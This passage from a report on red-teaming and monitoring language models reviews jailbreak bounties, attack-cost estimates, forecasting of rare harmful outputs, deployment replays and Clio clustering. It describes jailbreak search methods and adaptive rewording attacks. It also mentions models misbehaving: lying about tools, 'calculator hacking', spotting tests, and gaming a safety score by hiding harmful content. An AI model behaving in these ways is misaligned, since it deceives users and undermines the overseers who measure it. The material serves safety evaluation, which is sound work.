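With a fixed target, a company can compare this month's model with last month's. But the result also depends on how well the defenders prepared for the test. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that defenders who know the risk categories in advance often strengthen the system against them, so testers who use the same categories are less successful. A falling success rate may therefore reflect preparation for those categories rather than better protection against unlisted misuse.

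Feffer and colleagues tested how much red-teaming instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm, naming the harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. This gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then used each version to attack five downloadable models.

On average, attackers succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broad instructions, 16.1% with the middle ones and 17.3% with the most specific. The differences were larger in some cases. On the heavily guarded model GLM-5.2, attackers succeeded in 13.9% of attempts with a broad instruction to cause physical harm, but in 5.1% with an instruction about loss of life. This may be because naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, or because a broad instruction lets the attacker succeed with a milder harm, since the scoring combined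 harms of different severity.

The experiment counted successes, not new kinds of harm, so it can't show that open-ended goals add new harms to a list. It does show that a low success rate is partly due to the instructions. Feffer and colleagues therefore want testers to publish, or at least describe, their instructions, and they warn that an exercise can't rule out harms nobody was asked to look for.

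Public exercises tend to have fixed targets even when anyone can join. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. A US government pilot enrolled 457 adults, who had to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. An exercise in Singapore looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. At a security conference, some of the best performers from the US pilot attacked office software in six preset risk categories. The organisers also asked them how useful the categories were. This is the closest any of the organisers came to asking what the list had left out, though Kennedy and colleagues don't say whether the testers named any missing harms.

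Companies have made few written commitments to look for new kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on plans to discover new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 noted that red teaming might reveal such risks, but no company described a process meant to find them. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company can run an open-ended search without promising one, as Anthropic did in 2022. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the scoring.

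*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red teams concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that are already in the news. This may explain why open searches are rare, since a misuse that nobody has listed fits none of these descriptions.

There is therefore little published evidence on open-ended searches. The 2022 crowd found some unexpected topics, and Anthropic's tests before releasing its computer-use tool revealed a new way to produce and spread spam. Both show that people can find things without being told exactly what to look for, but neither shows how many unlisted misuses a given amount of effort would find.

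Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining an open search with a taxonomy of known attacks. The open search should probably come first, because testers who start with the company's taxonomy are likely to think in its categories. It makes sense to let them work without it for a few days, then show it to them and ask what is missing.

### How to grade the results

People often disagree about what counts as a success. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When they had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 conversations, agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

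For known requests, a rubric can solve much of this problem. Graders collect answers from a model without working safeguards, list the harmful details in them, and check how many of those details a new answer contains. Timm and colleagues combined a rubric with two other automated graders, which judged whether the answer complied and whether it was relevant. On 600 responses labeled by humans, this system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (33% in biology). The published counts of jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Scattered false alarms are also very unlikely to make an attack count as a universal jailbreak, because it had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field.

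Nobody can write a rubric for a harm that isn't on the list. Even defining harm may narrow what red teamers look for. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't, though the instructions also differed in other ways.

An open search therefore needs people who can judge whether an odd result is harmful, whether anyone would plausibly do it, and whether it is already on the list. The results that don't fit any listed category may be the most useful. When Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers 20 topic labels for sorting the attacks, "Other" was a common choice. A company that reports only the named categories leaves those attacks out.

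### How to pay, and what Anthropic's bounty bought

How testers are paid affects how they test. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 mostly earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some responded by reusing one template with different words filled in. Hourly pay removes the reward for volume but gives testers little reason to persist with a hard problem. Bounties pay for success, so they suit hard problems where success is clearly defined.

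Anthropic has used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results for four versions. Testers had to find one strategy that would make a guarded Claude model answer eight questions about such weapons in detail. Their pay rose with the number of questions it answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

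Anthropic changed the rules for the last two versions. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. It clarified what counted as a universal jailbreak and gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics. It also stopped charging testers' attempts against a fixed credit and replaced four of the eight questions.

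In the following table, a "high-risk" jailbreak is one that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a "universal" jailbreak is one that got it to answer all eight.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
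| Answer checked together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one (new rules) | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version (new rules) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. This is a good result, but one jailbreak is too few to show that this version is stronger than the previous one. If the two were equally strong and each attempt were independent, testers would have found at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest version's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

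The rule changes make comparisons even harder. Higher rewards and clearer grading should have helped testers find more jailbreaks. But four questions were new, and lower pay for partial results gave testers less reason to submit a jailbreak that answered six questions, even though it still counted as high-risk.

A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A company relying on the bounty alone would have thought the system was stronger than it was.

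None of the four campaigns asked testers to look for misuse beyond the eight listed questions. A tester who discovered that Claude could help with some unforeseen crime would have earned nothing for it. Bounties could reward testers for finding new kinds of misuse, but a panel would have to judge each claim, and testers couldn't know beforehand what would count. A fixed fee for a few weeks' work, with a bonus for findings that the panel accepts as new, would probably attract more people to such an uncertain search.

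### What a jailbreak costs an attacker

FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak, rather than what a company is willing to pay for one through a bounty. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

Their imaginary attacker draws combinations of known jailbreak components at random and tries each on eight requests. If a combination fails on more than half, the attacker drops it. Otherwise the attacker runs it on about 100 requests to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly a product:

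cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

A further correction accounts for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks that are all versions of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ones, so the correction raises the estimated effort.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
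|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |

The last two figures are statistical lower limits. After 1,000 random failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work. Each limit is the average cost of searching at that rate, so a lucky attacker could spend less. The cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they also depend on the procedure. Skipping the eight-request screen would raise the median cost for Grok 4.5 across the five fields from $164 to $925. The order of the companies stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

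The gap matters because someone Claude refuses can try Grok instead. The gap varies by field, though, and for biology, random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models.

The zeros for Claude and GPT cover only attacks prepared in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack after each response, which they consider especially effective against the strongest defences. They describe their standard as a minimum. A model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use. Better attacks may still work on a model that passes, and it may still be open to misuse in fields the test doesn't cover.

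### When to stop

Someone has to decide whether another week of testing is worth the money. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies an answer from ecology to software testing. A biologist who samples insects in a rain forest never catches every species. But if many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more to find, and if nearly every species has turned up repeatedly, few remain that the same sampling method could catch.

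The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives it as

chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all findings

If a red team has 400 findings and 12 types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next finding is a new type is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%, so the team should expect one new type in about every 33 further findings. If each finding costs $500 (an invented figure), the next new type will cost about $17,000, and the company can decide whether to pay that. A related formula estimates how many types remain unseen by squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is 144 ÷ 12, or 12 more types.

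The 3% is approximate. In a repeat of the exercise, the number of types seen once could easily be 8 or 16, which would give 2% or 4%. A mathematical guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a version by McAllester and Ortiz. With at least 95% probability, the error for N findings is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

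For 400 findings, the worst-case error is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true chance as high as 29%. Reducing that error to one point would take more than 250,000 findings. The real error is usually far smaller, but a company shouldn't treat 3% as a proven limit.

The estimate also assumes that each finding is an independent draw and that the odds of finding each type stay the same. Red teams often break both conditions. If 200 of the 400 findings came from one worker's template, removing them would double the estimate to 6%. If a bounty pays only for the first report of each problem, nobody submits repeats, so almost every type appears once and the estimate stays near 100% even when little is left to find. The estimate also depends on how broad the categories are, because broad ones can hide new findings and narrow ones can split similar findings into separate types.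 A team should therefore fix its categories before it starts counting.

The odds change when developers patch what testers find, and when testers learn from one another. Böhme saw the second effect in a program that searches for bugs by building on its own discoveries. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the code under test and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. A red team can also find more than forecast when one new idea leads to others.

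A more serious error arises when real attackers differ from the testers. The estimate covers only what the same testers would find next, with the same access, instructions and habits, and not what criminals will try. Böhme compares the limits of a testing tool to a net that can't hold insects smaller than its mesh. Anthropic's 2022 crowd could have continued until almost every attack repeated an earlier one. The estimate would then have been close to zero even if nobody had asked for harmful code.

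Suppose 20% of real attackers use a model for voice fraud, and no tester has thought of it. At least 20% of real misuse will then be of a type missing from the findings, even if the estimate of that share is 3%. More testing by the same people might lower the estimate, but the actual share would still be at least 20%.

The same problem affects what graders can recognise. If nobody realises that an answer would help a fraudster, it never enters the count.

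A company can check for this by bringing in a second group with different backgrounds, such as fraud investigators or people who speak other languages, and not showing them the first group's results. If 25 of the second group's first 100 findings are of types the first group never found, then when the first group stopped, the chance that a finding from people like the second group would be of a new type was about 25%, not 3%. The company should then keep testing and probably hire more people with backgrounds like the second group's.

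## Predicting rare failures at full scale from small tests

A model can refuse 1,000 harmful requests in a test and still help many attackers after release. As with FAR.AI's 1,000 random jailbreaks, a perfect record can't rule out a success rate of about 3 in 1,000, even if the test requests are a random sample of the requests users will send. Over a billion such requests, that rate would produce about three million successes. To rule out a rate above one in a billion by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion refusals in a row.

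Developers therefore need to learn more from each test. Researchers at Anthropic measure how close each request comes to succeeding and extrapolate from the closest ones. OpenAI replays real conversations through an unreleased model and counts the bad replies.

### How close a request comes to succeeding

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small downloadable models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

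*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) bases its forecasts on each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt produces the behavior being tested for. Measuring p distinguishes a query with a 1% chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, whereas an ordinary test usually records a refusal for both.

One quantity that Jones and colleagues forecast is the worst-query risk, the highest p among all the queries that users will send. It is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak. Another is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds if the model answers each of them once:

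aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, though no single query looks dangerous. An attacker can get the same effect by repeating one query. If it works 4.6% of the time, 50 attempts have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Extending a line beyond the test

The forecast starts by turning each test query's elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

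ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and 10 in 1,000 at the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Among n queries after release, the worst should score near the level that only one query in n exceeds. At that level, which we can call ψₙ, the share S is 1/n:

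log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, rearranging gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

and reversing the definition of the score turns this back into a probability:

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Suppose that the top 1-in-100 query in a test has a p of 0.1% and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 1%. Their −log p values are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold rise in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 2/3. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold rise multiplies it by 2/3 again.

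| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues print the formula for ψₙ with the wrong sign in front of b, so anyone who applies the method should derive the formula from the line instead. In this example, the printed formula would give 99% for 10,000 queries instead of 4.6%.

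The forecast is sensitive to the few most dangerous test queries. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a p of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 29%. If it had a p of 0.5%, the forecast would fall to 4.4%. A line fitted to ten points varies less than one fitted to two, but Jones and colleagues warn that chance differences between test sets still affect it.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy, rather than prove, that elicitation scores follow this pattern. When language models are trained, errors fall along a predictable curve as computing power grows, and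 they treat sending more queries as a similar kind of search. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether models would reveal information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

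| | Line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for aggregate risk, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on every measure, and it was less likely to give false reassurance because its forecasts were usually too high. Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of more than 3,000. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be in that 28%.

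These figures measure the chance that a model produces one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers, but an attacker would accept any correct wording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word, such as a necessary ingredient. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten for assuming that the worst query after release would be no worse than the worst in the test. When no test query worked more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, the forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries.

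The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap AI attacker that could send many queries and an expensive one that wrote better queries. It picked the more successful attacker in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

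All the Claude models in the study date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this before a release would take billions of queries.

### Later tests and the problem of rare kinds of query

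The forecast did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to eleven downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters, using real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast was too low for at least some numbers of queries. At the number of queries where each model's forecast did worst, the true chance for the worst prompt was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

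Schwarzer and Niekum fitted these lines to tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and producing an offensive first word is a poor proxy for helping with a weapon. Forecasts for the best current models might therefore not miss by as much. But the result gives no reason to expect larger models to be easier to forecast. Among the Gemma 3 models, the forecast was off by a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter model and by a factor of 246 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

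Some of the error is chance. With ten points, the usual fitting procedure tends to put the forecast slightly too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The true curve may also bend. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast five other scores, such as reply length, from tests of 5,000 prompts, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. They think some of these scores have a ceiling, which the straight-line forecast exceeds. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same margin.

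The most dangerous error happens when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a release that handles ten billion would receive about a hundred. The line would describe only the common prompts. If a model's behaviour on those reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, a better formula would not fix the forecast.

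Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecasts become accurate. A gentle version of this training cut the squared error on toxic prompts to about a third and barely changed the model's other behaviour. But a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful part of an answer to a place the score doesn't cover. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

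Angell and colleagues report a more encouraging forecast. They had the model Grok 3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to predict the worst results from the rest. The predictions were close, but the larger group was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one. Because the researchers divided the queries at random, both groups also probably contained versions of most requests. Forecasting for a thousand times as many queries, or for a kind of request missing from the test, is much harder.

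Their more useful contribution may be a cheaper way to measure elicitation probabilities. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the altered model gives it

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a success. The average of these values, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates p for the original model. With 500 samples, the method can measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using precise estimates of this kind, from a different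 method, in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

### Attackers who adapt

Better measurements don't help if attackers send different queries from those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, and assumed that attackers don't adjust to the model's answers. But a real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, keep whatever brought the model closer to complying, and try again.

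Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of complying with a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. One of 25 rewordings written by Grok raised the chance to 19%. The researchers had asked Grok only for paraphrases, whereas an attacker would look for a wording that works.

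Attackers who adapt also violate the forecast's assumption that n queries are n independent draws. A skilled attacker may need only a few hundred attempts to find a query that random sampling would produce once in a million. The expert in FAR.AI's tests, for example, was far more efficient than random search. Once one person finds a query that works, others can copy it, so the worst query may account for thousands of attempts instead of one.

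Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when the attacks change. In their password game, users try to get a model to reveal a secret it has been told to protect. When the researchers fitted the line to the mildest family of attacks and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Their mathematics suggests a partial correction. If a developer believes that, above some level of danger, queries are at most r times as common among real users as in the test, the developer can forecast for r × n queries instead of n. In the worked example, an r of 100 would turn 10,000 queries into a million and raise the forecast for the worst query from 4.6% to 26%. The result is still an estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit, and someone has to choose r. If the test contains no example of a new kind of attack, there may be no value of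 r that is large enough.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount at the extremes, so the problem remains even when test queries closely match real ones overall. It would help more to take test queries from people who are trying to defeat the model, including their attempts after several refusals. Even then, the forecast would cover only the methods those people know. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the line, which would make the forecast less dependent on the original test.

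### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses past conversations so that it doesn't have to invent test queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers then fix the grading instructions, count how often each known kind occurs, and freeze the results as forecasts. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

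Replaying real conversations as tests also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from actual use and almost 100% of conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour, from helping with violent crime to lying about the results of a web search. When the rate of harmful content changed by at least half between releases, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The company's existing test, a set of adversarial prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

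Those percentages stand for 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the replays and 7 out of 13 for the adversarial prompts. Three of the prompts' six errors were ties in the extremism category, where the prompts produced no extremist content from either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. Without that category, the replays would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. The replays still look better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

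Most forecasts of the rates themselves were within a factor of two to five, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table below shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremist content or help | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
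| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast would have badly misled a developer who trusted it, because it was about 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, since a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict how users will change.

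Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for OpenAI's previous model would have worked about as well overall as the replays. This assumption would have been closer in 9 of the 20 categories, and the replays were no better on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. The replays did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody knows before the release which ones they are.

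Williams and colleagues registered only the first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the replay software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Neither set was clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would not change. The team reconstructed its forecasts for earlier models when the outcomes already existed.

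Outside researchers can try a less accurate version of this method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent private conversations with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions from the older conversations about which of two models would behave better were still right 64% of the time. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly compare companies without seeing private data.

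### What replays can reveal about misuse

Old conversations include real attempts at misuse, so replaying them with a new model before release is a useful way to check whether weakened safeguards would let it help with more of those attempts. In its current form, though, this method would miss much of the misuse that matters most.

The study excluded traffic from the API, the coding agent Codex and business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Guru and colleagues found that malicious operators are common on some of the excluded routes, notably coding agents. A careful criminal also has good reason to choose the settings that share the least data.

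Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has tried using a second AI model to imitate those systems' responses. Using 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees, it produced simulated sessions that an AI judge could hardly tell from real ones. The employees' sessions presumably contained little deliberate misuse, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well the method would reproduce an attack.

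Even in ordinary chat, the replay stops after one reply. The user wrote the earlier messages to a different model, and the study doesn't capture how an attacker would respond to the new one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result concerned overall rates of bad behaviour. An attacker who spends an hour trying to get past a model's refusals may behave quite differently from the average user. People also tend not to ask for things they know a model can't do, so old conversations contain few requests that depend on the new model's abilities.

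The audit is also limited for novel misuse because it looked for new ways the model misbehaved, not new ways people used it. If a gang invented a fraud in which each request looked innocent and the model answered each one correctly, the audit would find nothing wrong with the replies. OpenAI describes the method as able to forecast any property of a model in use, so a company could in principle look for suspicious patterns in users' requests as well. But it would have to recognise the fraud from parts of single conversations, and the evidence might be spread over many accounts.

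OpenAI says that its replay experiments also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A type of misuse just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a misuse happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers. OpenAI presents the replays as a supplement to red teaming.

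By contrast, a deliberate search for failures can find extreme ones without showing how likely they are in use, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. A developer who finds a dangerous query this way can repair the weakness, but still has to estimate how often users would run into it.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Extending the line forecasts what happens when more people query the same model. It doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do. Replays test the next model, but only on requests people made to an earlier one. A sudden gain in ability between models could therefore make a new misuse possible without affecting either forecast.

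Developers rely on separate tests of dangerous abilities to notice such gains. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology risk threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large gain in advance.

Specialists predicted that AI would become skilled at virology years later than it did, which gives this doubt some support. A test given to a finished model can at best show that a jump has already happened. If a new safeguard takes months to build, a developer who waits for that result will have to delay the release or go ahead without the safeguard. It is safer to start building the safeguard while the tests still show a comfortable margin.

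## Finding unknown misuse in live traffic

If nobody thought of a misuse before release and no test happened to include it, the developer's next chance to notice it is in live traffic, the messages people exchange with the released model. Companies usually monitor this traffic with classifiers. Anthropic can run several on Claude at once, each for a different kind of harm, and combines them with human review.

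In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain why classifiers do badly against new misuse. Developers typically train a classifier to recognise a specific set of harms, so it isn't trained to flag others. Reviewers could find the missing harms by reading unflagged traffic, but there is far too much of it, and reading it would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. A classifier also scores one exchange at a time. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and reviewers can only tell which from the pattern over many exchanges.

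Anthropic has added two systems that look for these patterns. Clio compares conversations across many users, while hierarchical summarization usually follows one user over many exchanges.

### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses Claude models to summarise conversations and group the summaries. Analysts can browse the groups without deciding beforehand what to search for.

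| Step | What happens | Privacy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A small Claude model describes each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted | Instructions tell the model to omit private details |
| Group | Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and collects similar summaries into clusters | Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts |
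| Name | A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description | The model again omits private details, and a further check removes any cluster that still contains them |
| Arrange | Claude places the clusters under broader headings, in several levels | Analysts see clusters but no conversations |

One user in a public collection of chats asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put a summary of the chat in a cluster about developing language models, then under machine learning, and finally under a broad heading about explaining concepts and solving problems. Analysts can start from the broad headings and work down, or view all the clusters on a map and colour them by growth rate, language or share of refused requests. This can help them notice a fast-growing cluster they weren't looking for.

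The filters in the table apply in full only when Anthropic uses Clio for research. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, because they might discard the small or identifiable groups that investigators need to find. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their tool cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations to run at 2024 prices, so a provider could afford to run it often. Running it only once a week could add up to a week to the time it takes to detect misuse. Staff time to check the clusters is probably a tighter limit than cost.

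### How accurate the groups are

Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some requests. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in the cluster Clio put them in.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to discuss such topics explains some of the drop, partly because it made the artificial conversations worse.

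These figures are weak evidence of how well Clio finds unknown misuse, because the researchers supplied the 20 correct headings and Clio only had to file its own clusters under them. Researchers can't supply a heading for a kind of misuse they haven't thought of. When Clio had to write the headings itself, most of them were sensible, though it filed many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered fixing computer problems.

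The test topics were also common, averaging nearly a thousand conversations each, whereas a new misuse might appear in five. If clusters held about 100 conversations, those five might be grouped with 95 harmless ones on a similar subject, and the sample Claude reads to name the cluster might include none of the five. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

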